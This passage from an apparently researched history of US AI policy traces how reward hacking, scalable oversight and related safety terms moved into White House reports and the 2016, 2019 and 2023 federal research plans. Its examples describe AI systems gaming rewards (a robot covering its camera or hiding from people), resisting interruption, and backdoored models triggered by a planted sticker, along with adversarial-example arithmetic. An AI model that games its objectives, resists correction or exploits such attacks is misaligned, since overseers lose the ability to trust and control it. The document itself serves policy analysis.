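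The two printings of X's response also differ slightly. One refers to care for "the handicapped, the elderly", while the other has "differently-abled people, people in old age". Both give the same explanation of scalable oversight, and an official who relied on it would have concluded that the answer to scarce supervision is a more autonomous machine. Somebody at X evidently revised the wording with some care but left this explanation unchanged, so X's staff probably did not see it as a mistake.

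### What the worried respondents proposed

The Future of Humanity Institute offered OSTP four "shovel ready" research topics that it thought would help with long-term concerns. Two, scalable oversight and reward hacking, share their names with problems in *Concrete Problems*. The others were value learning and interruptibility. An interruptible algorithm has no incentive to resist human interference, so people can halt it in an emergency.

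The institute defined reward hacking as a destructive solution that comes from taking an objective very literally. This definition is broader than the one in *Concrete Problems*, since it also covers the robot that takes its objective literally and knocks over the vase. But the institute's example, a system that causes problems to collect the reward for solving them, has the same fault as the vacuum cleaner that dumps out its dirt to collect it again. For scalable oversight, the institute cited Paul Christiano, one of the paper's six authors. The shared terms therefore came from people who worked closely together, so the institute's response is not a separate origin for them.

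The Council's staff included scalable oversight and reward hacking in the report's safety section but left out interruptibility and value learning, as one would expect if they had copied the terms from the paper and not from the institute. The institute's response may still have helped persuade them that the paper was worth quoting.

Ian Goodfellow's response for OpenAI (90), then a nonprofit laboratory, dealt with the "very long term". He wanted systems that are "aligned with their users' values" and can learn what people want without specific rules, and he asked for public funding so that researchers could start early. The Council's staff also cited a paper on adversarial machine learning by Goodfellow and two colleagues in the report's passage on how machine learning works, 24 pages before the five problems. They used it to illustrate how trained models fail unpredictably, describing images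 that look like random noise to a person but that a model confidently labels as an object.

Andrew Critch of MIRI (84) wanted researchers to learn a "security mindset", which means searching creatively for ways a system might fail instead of building it and seeing what happens. Lawmakers and computer security staff learn this from human opponents who look for loopholes. Critch expected powerful AI systems to find "clever" ways around their constraints in much the same way. His argument implies that a more capable machine needs better-designed constraints, which is a problem for the Council's summary of the paper.

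### Why the sceptics did not object

Several respondents thought talk of dangerous superintelligence was harmful. The US Chamber of Commerce (103) called fears of rogue AI a misunderstanding because they assume a machine can acquire "a will and consciousness of its own". The Niskanen Center (111), a Washington policy institute, wrote that doomsday scenarios belong in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". Sven Koenig, who responded for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (119), blamed the media and celebrity non-experts for the public's fear of superhuman machines.

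These respondents were still open to research on accidents, and some asked for it. The Chamber wanted the government to support "basic research into safety and bias questions". Ryan Hagemann, who wrote Niskanen's response, approvingly quoted the Future of Life Institute's argument for AI safety research. Koenig warned that people who overestimate an AI system may use it carelessly and cause harm by accident. Booz Allen Hamilton (108), a consulting firm, complained of "hysteria" over killer robots but also warned that systems may teach themselves bad behaviour "if they help to achieve an overly focused goal", which is close to a description of goal misspecification.

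The concept of accidents was acceptable partly because it requires no assumptions about machine minds. The Chamber wrote that AI "operates within the parameters that humans permit". A robot that covers its camera to improve its score is operating within those parameters, because the person who wrote its reward function permitted it. A reader can therefore accept the Chamber's statements about sentience and still want the reward function rewritten.

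There were also commercial reasons. CPS-VO (2016), an online community for researchers on computer-controlled physical systems, advertised the Pittsburgh workshop by saying that safety and control were becoming more important to the adoption of AI than better algorithms. The Council's staff likewise reported that concern about safety and control was one of the main barriers to using AI in the real world. Companies that want to sell robots have good reason to support research that makes customers trust them. X presented the five problems as a way to make "better and safer real-world products", and in the same response it warned against early and prescriptive rules, which would impose duties that a research agenda did not.

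The worried respondents saw the same research as a starting point. The Future of Humanity Institute expected work on present algorithms to help with far more capable ones later. The Council's committee similarly concluded that concerns about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy, because the sensible measures were almost the same whether or not those concerns were justified.

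Conn, who watched all four White House workshops, noticed that many speakers likewise insisted on discussing only short-term issues, then described research on control, transparency and bias, which she thought would matter for advanced AI too. Her employer, the Future of Life Institute, had an interest in that conclusion, but the responses give it some support.

This agreement was about the subject more than the vocabulary, and the Chamber, Booz Allen and AAAI used none of the five terms in their responses. There was also a less visible disagreement about what causes harm. The Chamber attributed harmful results to biased data or to people who misuse AI, and it proposed better data as a remedy, which would not stop a robot from covering its camera.

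### "Common sense" and reward hacking

The five problems appear on page 33 of the report, in a section called "Safety and Control". The Council's staff introduced them by contrasting the "closed world" of the laboratory with the "open world", where a system meets objects and situations that its designers did not anticipate. They then quoted the paper's list in full and added that a machine's intelligence can be "deep but narrow". For example, a robot might be superhuman at detecting dirt yet fail to keep a wet mop away from an electrical outlet. They suggested that one way to describe the overall problem is "how can we give intelligent machines common sense?"

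Amodei also used this phrase in Conn's interview, where he explained negative side effects by saying that people have common sense and current machine learning systems do not. He compared the systems to small children who lack the common sense to do quite the right thing. In its response to OSTP, AAAI made "broad commonsense knowledge" the subject of its first fundamental research question, because systems need it to operate in open environments. The staff could have taken the phrase from either source, from a workshop speaker or from ordinary English.

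The summary fits several of the problems well. A robot that knew about electricity would not need to experiment with the outlet, and one that knew phones are valuable would ask fewer questions about stray objects. Under distributional shift, common sense would help a robot notice that an office is not a factory, but the robot would still need a way to judge how far to trust what it had learned.

Reward hacking is different because the robot may not lack any knowledge. It can know that covering its camera does not clean the floor, but its reward depends on what the camera records, so this knowledge gives it no reason to uncover the lens. One example the staff quoted on the same page is a robot that hides when people are around so that they can't tell it about new types of messes. Hiding like this requires more common sense than honest cleaning does, because the robot has to understand where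 people go, what they notice and what they are likely to say.

In the interview, Amodei drew a comparison with a dishonest human cleaner who shoves the mess into a closet where the owner won't look. Such a cleaner doesn't lack common sense. Seth Baum, the other guest, gave the example of a pupil who can't solve a maths problem and evades the instruction, despite understanding it, by writing "the answer" in the space marked for it.

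Greater capability can make the problem worse. Suppose that one in every hundred strategies open to a robot is a trick that scores higher than honest work, and that the robot examines strategies at random and chooses the best it finds. The chance that it finds at least one trick among n strategies is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

With 10 strategies the chance is about 10 per cent, with 100 it is 63 per cent, and with 500 it is more than 99 per cent. These figures are invented, and a real system doesn't search at random, but a better optimiser is generally more likely to find any flaw in its objective. One that also understands people and buildings has more strategies to try. This was Critch's concern about machines that work around their constraints.

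The summary can be defended if "common sense" includes understanding the purpose of an instruction and acting on it, as it does in ordinary speech. A robot with that kind of common sense would not cover its camera. But this wider meaning includes having the right goal, which the designer failed to write down. Knowing what people want helps only if the objective gives the system a reason to act on that knowledge. The staff did present common sense as just "one way" to describe the problem, and they printed the full list above the summary, so a careful reader could compare the two.

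The contrast between closed and open worlds has a similar limitation. It fits distributional shift almost perfectly but reward hacking less well, because a flawed reward can cause reward hacking even in a familiar laboratory on the first day of training.

The choice of words could also affect what a government funds. AAAI proposed labelled data sets about everyday situations as a way to teach machines common sense. An agency that accepted the Council's summary might reasonably fund those data sets, which would teach robots more about objects such as outlets and vases. But the work on reward hacking that Amodei and colleagues recommended concerned the design of objectives.

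The Council's staff wrote that researchers were making slow progress on these problems. Elsewhere in the report, they gave a housecleaning robot as capable as a person as an example of a milestone on the way to general AI, which they thought was at least decades away. A reader of both passages might conclude that the cleaning robot's faults could wait, although "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had proposed experiments that researchers could begin at once.

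The report also contains a safety proposal that fits poorly with the paper. Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, argued at the workshop that the best available protection was extensive testing, in which developers would make a long list of bad outcomes and build specialised tests to rule them out. The staff illustrated this with the photo program that labelled Black people as gorillas, which had passed tests of its overall accuracy. A test aimed at human faces might well have caught that error. But the first of the five problems, printed a page later, is how to protect a robot's surroundings without specifying everything it should not disturb. Moore's method depends on a list that Amodei and colleagues thought nobody could complete, and the staff did not comment on the difference.

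### Where Recommendation 19 came from

The report ends with 23 recommendations. In Recommendation 19, the Council called on AI professionals, safety professionals and their professional societies to "work together to continue progress toward a mature field of AI safety engineering". The idea could have come from AAAI's response or from the Pittsburgh workshop.

AAAI's response has the closest wording to the recommendation, and AAAI is a professional society, the kind of body the recommendation addresses. The society told OSTP that "a discipline of AI Safety Engineering should be created" and that the government should fund research in it. It wanted the discipline to study safety practices in other branches of engineering, because it considered loss of control of an AI system "no different" from loss of control of other autonomous systems. Seven years earlier, AAAI's own panel had treated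 loss of control mostly as a fear from films. The society now treated it as an engineering problem, though it added that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence.

In the report, the Council's staff wrote that "a common theme" in Pittsburgh was the need to connect AI methods with the broader field of safety engineering. They wrote that builders of aircraft, power plants, bridges and vehicles had much to teach AI practitioners, including how to construct a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. The organisers had planned to discuss this. CPS-VO's *Safety and Control for AI Systems* (2016) gave the workshop's central question as how to get AI researchers, the people who apply AI and the people who assure its safety to collaborate productively. The organisers' invitation also reached safety specialists outside AI when Petras forwarded it to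 a system safety mailing list on 17 June (*Invitation to attend White House / CMU Safe AI workshop*, 2016).

The recommendation's name for the field matches AAAI's response, and its call for two professions to cooperate matches the workshop. The word "mature" follows instead from the passage just before the recommendation, where the staff described how engineering fields develop from a craft into a profession.

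The shared name is not strong evidence of a connection, because "safety engineering" is an old term and anyone who had heard about it at an AI workshop could have added "AI" independently. The recommendation also differs in substance from AAAI's request. AAAI wanted government money to create a discipline, whereas the Council did not mention money and referred to continuing progress in a field that apparently already existed.

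The lack of a citation to AAAI does not settle the matter either. The staff did cite some individual responses, such as those from DeepMind and Human Rights Watch on autonomous weapons, so the omission slightly favours the workshop, which they credited in the text. But drafters often leave out a source that only confirmed what they had already decided to write.

The workshop and AAAI's response may not be separate sources. Horvitz, a former AAAI president, spoke in Pittsburgh on 27 June, almost four weeks before comments closed, and AAAI praised the workshops in its response. AAAI's committee could have taken the idea from the workshop and sent it back to the same officials in writing, or AAAI members could have brought the idea to Pittsburgh. A draft of the recommendation from before AAAI sent its response would suggest that the idea came from the workshop, while a drafter's note on the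 response would suggest that it came from AAAI. The published report and comments contain neither, so the recommendation could have come from either source.

### What the recommendations left out

None of the 23 recommendations names any of the five problems. Apart from Recommendation 19, the closest ones use older vocabulary. Recommendation 16 calls for "evidence-based verification and validation" when agencies use AI to make important decisions about individuals. Recommendation 22 is about making AI systems "secure and resilient to intelligent adversaries", a security goal that doesn't cover accidents. Recommendation 13 favours basic and long-term AI research but lists no topics. Recommendation 8 uses the word "scalable", but to describe an air traffic management system.

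The omission is understandable because the Council released a separate research plan with the report, and technical research problems fit better there than among proposals on open data, drones and personnel exchange. The recommendations also had to make sense to agencies with no AI researchers on their staff.

The report quoted the five terms, but in its safety section the staff did not use them again in their own sentences. Quoting them preserved the paper's definitions, so X's version of scalable oversight did not replace the original. It also meant that the report did not instruct any agency to work on reward hacking or distributional shift. The closest it came to a programme for such work was AI safety engineering, which it left to professionals and their societies rather than a federal agency.

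## The federal research plans of 2016, 2019 and 2023 compared

With its report of October 2016, the White House released *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, in which the National Science and Technology Council set priorities for federal AI research. The government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. The Council issued new editions in 2019, under Donald Trump, and in 2023, under Joe Biden. Strategy 4 in each edition covers the safety and security of AI systems, so readers can compare that chapter across three administrations.

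### The 2016 plan and its footnote

The Council's AI subcommittee ordered the plan on 15 June 2016, six days before Dario Amodei and colleagues released *Concrete Problems*. NITRD then set up a task force under Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny, the director of IARPA. One of its members, John Launchbury of DARPA, spoke at the Pittsburgh safety workshop that June. Matheny's colleague Robert Rahmer shared a session there with Amodei.

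The task force cited *Concrete Problems* in a footnote to a sentence about the need for more investment in AI safety and security. The footnote, which begins "See, for instance," also lists the research priorities of Russell and colleagues, Dietterich and Horvitz's article, and a survey of responses to catastrophic risk by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy. The plan does not use any of the five problem names from *Concrete Problems*.

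The footnote cites the second version of the paper, but the companion report probably quotes the first. The drafters of the two documents may therefore have found the paper separately, even though they worked under the same subcommittee.

Some of the ideas do appear in the plan under other names.

| Problem in *Concrete Problems* | Nearest passage in the 2016 plan | What the passage lacks |
|---|---|---|
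| Negative side effects | Goal misspecification (Strategy 4) | Harm to things the goal does not mention |
| Reward hacking | Goal misspecification (Strategy 4) | A high score without the job done |
| Scalable oversight | Active learning (Strategy 2) | Any connection with safety |
| Safe exploration | Learning after deployment (Strategy 4) | Harm from the trial actions themselves |
| Distributional shift | Conditions "never considered" during design (Strategy 4) | The difference between training data and use |

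Goal misspecification is one of four challenges listed at the start of Strategy 4. The task force credited all four to Bornstein's defence roadmap, although this one probably came from elsewhere. It explained that human goals are hard to translate into computer instructions, so a system's programmed goals may not match what the programmer intended. The definition is accurate, and it covers both the robot that breaks the vase and the robot that covers its camera. But a research manager who read only this definition would not learn that these are different failures, or that preventing one might not prevent the other.

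The heading "emergent behavior" does match Bornstein's list, but the task force changed its meaning. Military engineers used it for the unintended results of several systems interacting. In the plan, it refers to a single system that keeps learning after deployment, largely without supervision, and so becomes hard to predict. This is the closest the plan comes to safe exploration. The task force was concerned with how the system would behave after learning, whereas Amodei and colleagues were also concerned with the damage it might do while learning. The task force did cite a 2011 paper, "Guaranteed safe online learning of a bounded system", but only to support a remark that AI could make travel safer.

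The passage on active learning is in Strategy 2, which deals with collaboration between people and machines. In active learning, a program asks an expert for the right answer only when it is unsure. The task force wanted researchers to extend the method to reinforcement learning and to build systems that interrupt people "only when necessary and appropriate". A cleaning robot that asks about phones but not candy wrappers would need both. Amodei and colleagues treated this as a safety problem, whereas the task force saw it as a way to reduce the amount of training data and to build trust. An agency could have funded much the same experiments under either description but would probably have judged the results differently, because a robot that asked half as many questions would count as a success under Strategy 2 even if it had started to throw away phones.

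Strategy 4 also has a box about a successful NASA program that detects signs of failure in spacecraft and aircraft. Lockheed Martin spent $70,000 to test it on a military transport plane and recovered ten times that amount through reduced maintenance costs and delays. The program uses AI to make aircraft safer, but it does not show how to make an AI system safe.

### Long-term safety in 2016

Strategy 4 ends with a paragraph on "long-term AI safety and value-alignment". The task force wrote that AI systems may eventually be capable of "recursive self-improvement", in which software makes substantial changes to itself. To keep such systems safe, they called for research on four things:

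- self-monitoring architectures, which check that a system still behaves consistently with its designers' original goals;
- confinement strategies, which prevent the release of a system while people evaluate it;
- value learning, in which a system infers the values, goals or intentions of its users;
- value frameworks that are "provably resistant to self-modification".

The first item closely resembles the self-monitoring proposal in Dietterich and Horvitz's article, which the footnote cites. Value learning and confinement were established terms in writing about superintelligence, which Russell and colleagues had summarised. The task force therefore borrowed from safety researchers' work on machines that did not yet exist.

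The last item conflicts with the concern about goal misspecification raised two pages earlier in the same chapter. Suppose a programmer writes the cleaning robot's goal as "no visible mess" and the robot later gains the ability to rewrite its own code. If its values provably resist self-modification, every later version will keep the mistaken goal. People could still correct the goal from outside if the framework resists only changes that the system makes to itself. The task force did not specify that limit, and MIRI's work on corrigibility was about how easily a system could come to resist outside changes too.

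The 2016 plan largely skips the "middle space" that Dario Amodei had claimed for his paper. The task force listed engineering difficulties that a military tester would recognise and discussed self-improving machines, but gave the faults of ordinary learning systems only one bullet point. This is possibly because the subcommittee had told the task force to favour research that industry was unlikely to fund, and most of the paper's six authors worked at Google or OpenAI. That can't be the whole explanation, because companies were also working on explainable systems and defences against attack, and both have their own headings in Strategy 4.

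### The 2019 update reprints the chapter

In August 2018, the Trump administration told the Council's Select Committee on AI to refresh the plan. A month later, NITRD (2018) asked the public whether the plan needed revision and which strategic aims to add, remove or change, with responses due by 26 October. NITRD lists 46 responses, less than a third of the number OSTP received in 2016. The responses are not all independent. The Computing Community Consortium, which represents academic computer scientists, reported that several societies had endorsed its response in a statement of their own. The list also includes both a joint entry from AAAI and three other societies and a separate response from AAAI.

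The question invited comments on the existing structure, and many respondents were content with it. Hagemann (2018) called the 2016 plan "a commendable step forward" in *Request for Information Response*. AAAI went through the strategies in order. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, wrote in the cover letter to *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019) that nobody had asked to remove any of the seven strategies. The Council added an eighth, on partnerships with the private sector. *Trends in Responses to the RFI on the Update to the 2016* plan (2020), a summary from the files of the National Security Commission on AI, describes the update as mostly the 2016 plan with one addition.

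In Strategy 4 of the 2019 plan, the Council's editors reprinted the 2016 chapter almost unchanged and added a new introduction. They kept the four challenges, the long-term paragraph and the footnote citing *Concrete Problems*. They corrected an author's name in the footnote from "K. S." to "K. Sotala" but added no work published after 2016, although researchers had published a great deal on AI safety since then.

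### Wrong actions, wrong lessons and leaks

The new introduction deals mainly with attackers. It names adversarial examples, which can make an AI system act wrongly; data poisoning, which can make it learn something false; and model inversion, which can make it reveal what it should keep private.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a system misreads it. A simplified classifier shows why a tiny change can be enough. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and reports a stop sign if the total is above zero. For a certain photograph the total is 1.5. An attacker who knows the weights moves every pixel by 0.02 in whichever direction lowers the total. The total falls by

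10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2,

which takes it to −0.5, and the classifier no longer reports a stop sign. A person would hardly notice the change. Random noise of the same strength pushes some pixels up and others down, so most of the effect cancels out. Its typical effect on the total is only

√10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02.

The attack is therefore a hundred times as strong as the noise. Real classifiers are more complicated, but this is one reason a system can pass tests with noisy images and still fail against an attacker.

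In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the training data so that the system learns something false. In model inversion, an attacker queries a trained system repeatedly and uses its answers to reconstruct information about its training data, such as a patient's record or a person's face.

The 2016 task force described adversarial machine learning in one paragraph near the end of the chapter, with the example of prosthetics that fool a face recognition system. The 2019 plan moved the topic to the front and used "robust" in a different sense. The 2016 text requires critical systems to be "robust in order to handle accidents" and also "secure" against deliberate attacks. In the introduction added in 2019, "robust" refers to resisting attackers, as in "provable robustness guarantees against classes of adversaries". The 2019 chapter also keeps the 2016 passage, two pages away from the new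 one, and the editors did not reconcile them.

The older passage seems to use "accidents" differently from Amodei and colleagues, who meant harmful behaviour by the AI system itself. A system that must "handle accidents" sounds more like one that keeps working when something goes wrong around it.

The kind of guarantee the 2019 writers wanted is precise but narrow. In the example above, no change of less than 0.015 per pixel can make the system classify the stop sign as something else, because 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.015 is 1.5. An engineer could prove this for every attack within that limit. But fog might change each pixel by 0.3, twenty times the limit, and the guarantee would not apply. A manager who saw "provably robust" on a data sheet might reasonably expect the system to cope with bad weather.

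The new introduction also drops the old chapter's distinction between verification and validation. It calls for new techniques to establish that a system meets its specifications, meaning that it does its job "and no more". That condition would rule out many side effects, but a system can meet its specification perfectly and still do the wrong thing if the specification is wrong. The reprinted text on the next page keeps the distinction for this reason, and the bullet on goal misspecification describes how specifications go wrong.

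### Three programmes against attacks

A sidebar in the 2019 chapter lists what agencies had done since 2016. IARPA announced two programmes in December 2018, and DARPA one in February 2019. The Council described them only as efforts to "combat a range of attacks on AI systems", but each corresponds closely to one of the three attacks in the introduction.

| Programme | Agency | Attack in the introduction | What it studied |
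|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) | DARPA | Adversarial examples | Defences that work against many kinds of deceptive input, and ways to test them |
| Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) | IARPA | Data poisoning | How to detect a hidden trigger in a finished model |
| Secure, Assured, Intelligent Learning Systems (SAILS) | IARPA | Model inversion | How to stop a model from leaking its training data |

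TrojAI shows how such an attack gets past ordinary testing. Suppose an attacker slips 200 pictures of stop signs, each with a small yellow square and labelled as a speed limit sign, into a training set of 20,000. The model learns to recognise ordinary stop signs, but also to classify those with a yellow square as speed limit signs. It then does very well when a developer tests it on 5,000 pictures without the square. If someone later puts a yellow sticker on a real stop sign, the model can mistake it for a speed limit sign. As with distributional shift, the test didn't measure how the model handles inputs that weren't in it. Here, though, someone chose the missing input deliberately, and the researchers in TrojAI had to find it by examining the model.

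The introduction matches the programmes, which suggests that whoever wrote it had them in mind, or that people from IARPA or DARPA helped to write it. Neither explanation is certain, because the Council credited the update to AI researchers and research administrators from across the government without saying who wrote each chapter. Either way, the new vocabulary described work that agencies had already decided to fund. The sidebar has no comparable programme on side effects, reward hacking or safe exploration. Its closest entry on accidents concerns the Department of Transportation's guidance for automated vehicles. Fourteen companies had published voluntary safety assessments by May 2019.

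### AAAI's sentence in the 2019 plan

One sentence in the new introduction probably draws on a public comment. AAAI (2018) repeated its 2016 call for a discipline of AI safety engineering and argued that the field could learn from other branches of engineering. The Council made a similar argument in June 2019, partly in the same words.

| AAAI, October 2018 | Strategy 4, June 2019 |
|---|---|
| "can learn much by studying" | "may benefit from borrowing" |
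| "existing practices in safety engineering in other engineering fields" | "existing practices in safety engineering in other fields" |
| "loss of control" | "potential misbehavior" |
| "other autonomous or semi-autonomous systems" | "non-AI autonomous or semi-autonomous systems" |

Seven words in a row are identical, and a second shared phrase follows at the same point in the argument. "Safety engineering" alone would prove very little, since anyone might use it, but a match this long is harder to explain by chance. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that one in 20 drafters with AAAI's text in front of them would reuse both phrases, and that one in 10,000 without it would produce them by chance. The match would then be 500 times as likely if the drafter had the text. Even much more cautious figures would make coincidence a poor explanation.

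The calculation considers only two explanations, borrowing and coincidence. Both texts could also have drawn on a third source, perhaps notes from the Pittsburgh workshop, where the same idea was a common theme. The match also doesn't show who did the copying, why, or which of AAAI's responses they used. The 2018 response is itself partly a reprint, and it calls Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, a "recent book" that prominent people had promoted "over the past year". OSTP published AAAI's 2016 response in September 2016, so a federal employee could have had the wording on file for almost three years.

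AAAI said that loss of control of an AI system is "no different" from loss of control of other autonomous systems, and this was its whole reason for studying other fields. The Council may well have taken part of its sentence from AAAI, but it replaced "loss of control" with the milder "potential misbehavior". In the next sentence it reversed AAAI's conclusion, writing that "AI-specific problems" make new techniques critical. It also left out AAAI's request for a funded discipline.

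The writers left out other parts of AAAI's response that were closer to the research on accidents. AAAI wanted AI to be "robust to un-modeled aspects of the world" and to monitor itself for failures, which fairly describes the problem of distributional shift. The writers therefore had a definition of robustness that didn't involve an attacker, but the new introduction uses the word only in connection with attacks.

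### Where did "containment" come from?

The last paragraph of the new introduction is quite unlike the rest. It calls for methods to make the "creation, evaluation, deployment, and containment of AI" safe and secure, and for these methods to "scale to match the capability and complexity of AI". It also calls for tests for "increasingly powerful systems". These concerns are typical of people who worry about very capable machines. The 2016 task force used "confinement" for much the same idea as "containment", and the older word still appears two pages later. An editor working from the old text would probably have kept it, so someone with a different vocabulary may have written the paragraph.

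AAAI is not an obvious source, since its comments on Strategy 4 do not mention containment. In the nearest passage, AAAI proposes that AI could monitor other AI systems and "safely shut them down" if they behave dangerously. OpenAI, which also responded in 2018 through Jack Clark, is a plausible source because its researchers had raised long-term safety with OSTP two years earlier. But its place on NITRD's list shows only that it took part in the process. A distinctive phrase shared by the paragraph and one of the 46 responses would be much stronger evidence, and without one the paragraph's origin remains unknown.

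The same paragraph touches on scalable oversight when it calls for safety metrics "defined by human evaluators' understanding", so that policymakers and the public can judge the results. This works while the evaluators understand the system. Amodei and colleagues were concerned with cases where proper evaluation takes too many resources, and a metric that depends on human understanding gets harder to apply as systems become more complex. The paragraph asks for methods that scale and metrics that people can follow, but it does not discuss how to get both.

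### Accidents, misuse and structure

A few months before the update, the political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe published *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) on the website Lawfare. They observed that people usually divide the risks into accidents, in which a system causes unintended harm, and misuse, in which a person uses a system to do harm. Both categories concern the last step before the harm, so Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a third, structure, for the pressures and incentives that lead up to it. One of their examples was the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Engineers had disabled its emergency brake, partly out of concern that an overcautious car would compare badly with competitors' cars. Either better software or less competitive pressure might have prevented the death.

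The attacks in the 2019 plan do not fit neatly into this division. When someone puts a sticker on a stop sign, the car behaves in a way its designers never intended, as in an accident, but the cause is a hostile person who is not misusing an AI system of their own. In the terms of Amodei and colleagues, this is a problem of "security", not "abuse". So the 2019 introduction moved the emphasis from accidents to security and added little about misuse in the ordinary sense.

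The change had advantages. A government has to plan for enemies, and research on accidents does not cover them. Attacks are also easier to turn into a research programme, because a manager can specify what the attacker knows and how much the attacker may change, then count how often the defence works. It is harder to write a contract for preventing side effects that nobody has thought of. The results can help with accidents too, since a method for finding hidden triggers might also find faults that no one planted.

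But an agency could solve all three problems in the introduction and still have a robot that covers its own camera. Even if stickers did not fool the robot's vision, its training data was clean and its memory was private, the reward an honest designer wrote would still be faulty. The reprinted bullet on goal misspecification covered this case, but it came with no new discussion or funding.

The 2019 plan omits structure almost entirely. AAAI had raised it in 2018, warning of an "arms race" for speed in financial trading and suggesting that the government consider limiting how fast and how widely machines make decisions, so that people could keep control. The Council had a reason to leave this out, because the plan "by design" dealt only with research and made no recommendations on regulation. Still, researchers can study competitive pressure without regulating it. Kratsios's letter presents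 American leadership in AI as the purpose of the plan, and an official with that aim had little incentive to ask whether competition might make systems less safe.

### The 2023 rewrite

OSTP asked for comments again in early 2022. Two of the responses, both titled *RFI Response* (2022) and dated 4 March, came from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank that studies threats to civilisation, and from Nabil for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which generally opposes regulation. The new plan followed 14 months later. In between, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and arguments about dangerous AI reached the front pages.

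The Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) lists a writing team of 27 people, ten of them from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Another member was Michael Littman of the National Science Foundation, a reinforcement learning specialist who had been an invited speaker at the 2016 Pittsburgh workshop. Littman knew the technical meaning of these terms, though his membership doesn't show that he wrote any particular sentence.

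The 2023 plan replaced the chapter on safety and security. It defined safety as reducing the risk that a system causes new harm, and security as monitoring the system's integrity, and it devoted half of the research programme to each. It dropped the four challenges from 2016 and the phrase "goal misspecification" that appeared in them.

| Idea in Strategy 4 | 2016 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
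| Wrong goals | Goal misspecification | Same text | Specification gaming; "goal alignment" |
| Attacks | One paragraph | Opening theme, plus the old paragraph | Half of the chapter |
| Keeping a system in | Confinement | Confinement and containment | Neither word |
| Learning people's values | Value learning | Same text | Not mentioned |
| Advanced AI | Recursive self-improvement | Same text | Existential risk |

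The 2023 plan kept some of the 2019 wording but replaced containment with monitoring. The 2019 plan called for safe "creation, evaluation, deployment, and containment", while the 2023 plan called for methods of "creating, evaluating, deploying, and monitoring AI". Containing a system means keeping it from acting outside set limits, whereas monitoring it means watching it, which an engineer can do even while the system is doing harm.

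The 2023 plan also reversed the 2019 plan's position on the phrase "safety by design". The 2019 plan warned that the phrase might give the false impression that only designers need to worry about safety. It called for attention to safety at every stage of a system's life, and concluded that safety and security "must be an important part of the AI R&D portfolio". The 2023 plan repeated the list of stages, citing the earlier plans, but concluded that "Safety by Design" must be an important part of the portfolio. The two conclusions are worded so similarly that a reader looking only for continuity of wording would miss the reversal. The intended policy was most likely the same, since the 2023 plan also called for safety at every stage.

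The 2023 plan adds "specification gaming", another name that researchers use for reward hacking. It defines the term as a system that "gradually learns to achieve numerical requirements but somehow avoids accomplishing the desired task". This preserves the essential point that a system can score well without doing the job, which neither earlier plan had explained. A robot that covers its camera meets the definition, but one that delivers its box and breaks a vase does not, because it has completed its task. The idea entered the research plan in the government's own words seven years after the Council's other report quoted *Concrete Problems*.

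However, the chapter oddly places specification gaming in a paragraph on long-term risks, next to the existential risk from artificial general intelligence, and describes these risks as "difficult to quantify currently". That is true of human extinction, but specification gaming is often easy to measure, at least in a test where the experimenter knows the right result. For the office robot that covers its camera, the written reward and the designer's own count differ by 10 points. It is much harder to estimate how often such failures will occur in systems that nobody can check. Placing the problem among distant dangers made it easy for an agency to postpone, although Amodei and colleagues had proposed experiments on it in 2016.

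The 2023 plan moves "goal alignment" again, mentioning the need for metrics for it in the half of the chapter on securing AI, beside protection against adversarial attack. This again treats a fault in the system's own objective as a matter of defence. The same half introduces red teaming, in which trusted people act as attackers. A red team might well discover that a robot covers its camera, but only if asked to look for mistakes in the goal as well as ways to break in.

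The long-term paragraph of the 2023 plan also covers structural risk. The plan warns of the "deep entangling" of AI systems into daily life, with large-scale effects on society or the environment that may be impossible to predict. Such effects need not come from a single accident or attacker, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant their third category, structure, for cases like these. Strategy 3 addresses ordinary misuse and calls for research on countering malicious uses such as deepfakes. The 2023 plan covers more kinds of risk than either predecessor, but most get only a sentence or two.

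The phrase "existential risk" has several possible sources. One is the response from GCRI, which works on catastrophic risk, but submitting a response is weak evidence of influence. By May 2023 the phrase was in newspapers every week, so a drafter could have picked it up without reading a public comment or a research paper.

In 2025, the second Trump administration requested comments on a successor to the 2023 update. In its AI Action Plan that July, the White House still described the new research plan as forthcoming and promised that it would prioritize interpretability, control and robustness. The 2023 update is the latest edition confirmed to have been published. If a fourth appears, it could use "robust" in any of at least three official senses: able to handle accidents, able to resist attackers, and well made.

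## Testimony, parliamentary inquiries and advisory panels, 2016 to 2021

The officials who wrote the federal research plans had time to read technical papers, and some were researchers themselves, but legislators learn about technical subjects mostly from witnesses. In the US Congress, a witness usually submits a written statement, summarises it aloud in about five minutes and answers questions. Members can send further questions after the hearing, and the committee prints the replies at the back of the transcript. A witness may therefore describe the same research to the same committee several times, at different lengths.

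### The Senate hearing of November 2016

On 30 November 2016, a Senate subcommittee under Ted Cruz held a hearing on "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". Seven weeks earlier, the White House had published its report quoting the five problems from *Concrete Problems*. Senate Commerce Committee staff mentioned the report's 23 recommendations in *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016). Cruz thought the hearing was the first in Congress on AI, according to the Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"* (2016), although an Air Force witness had told a House committee about research on autonomous systems a year before.

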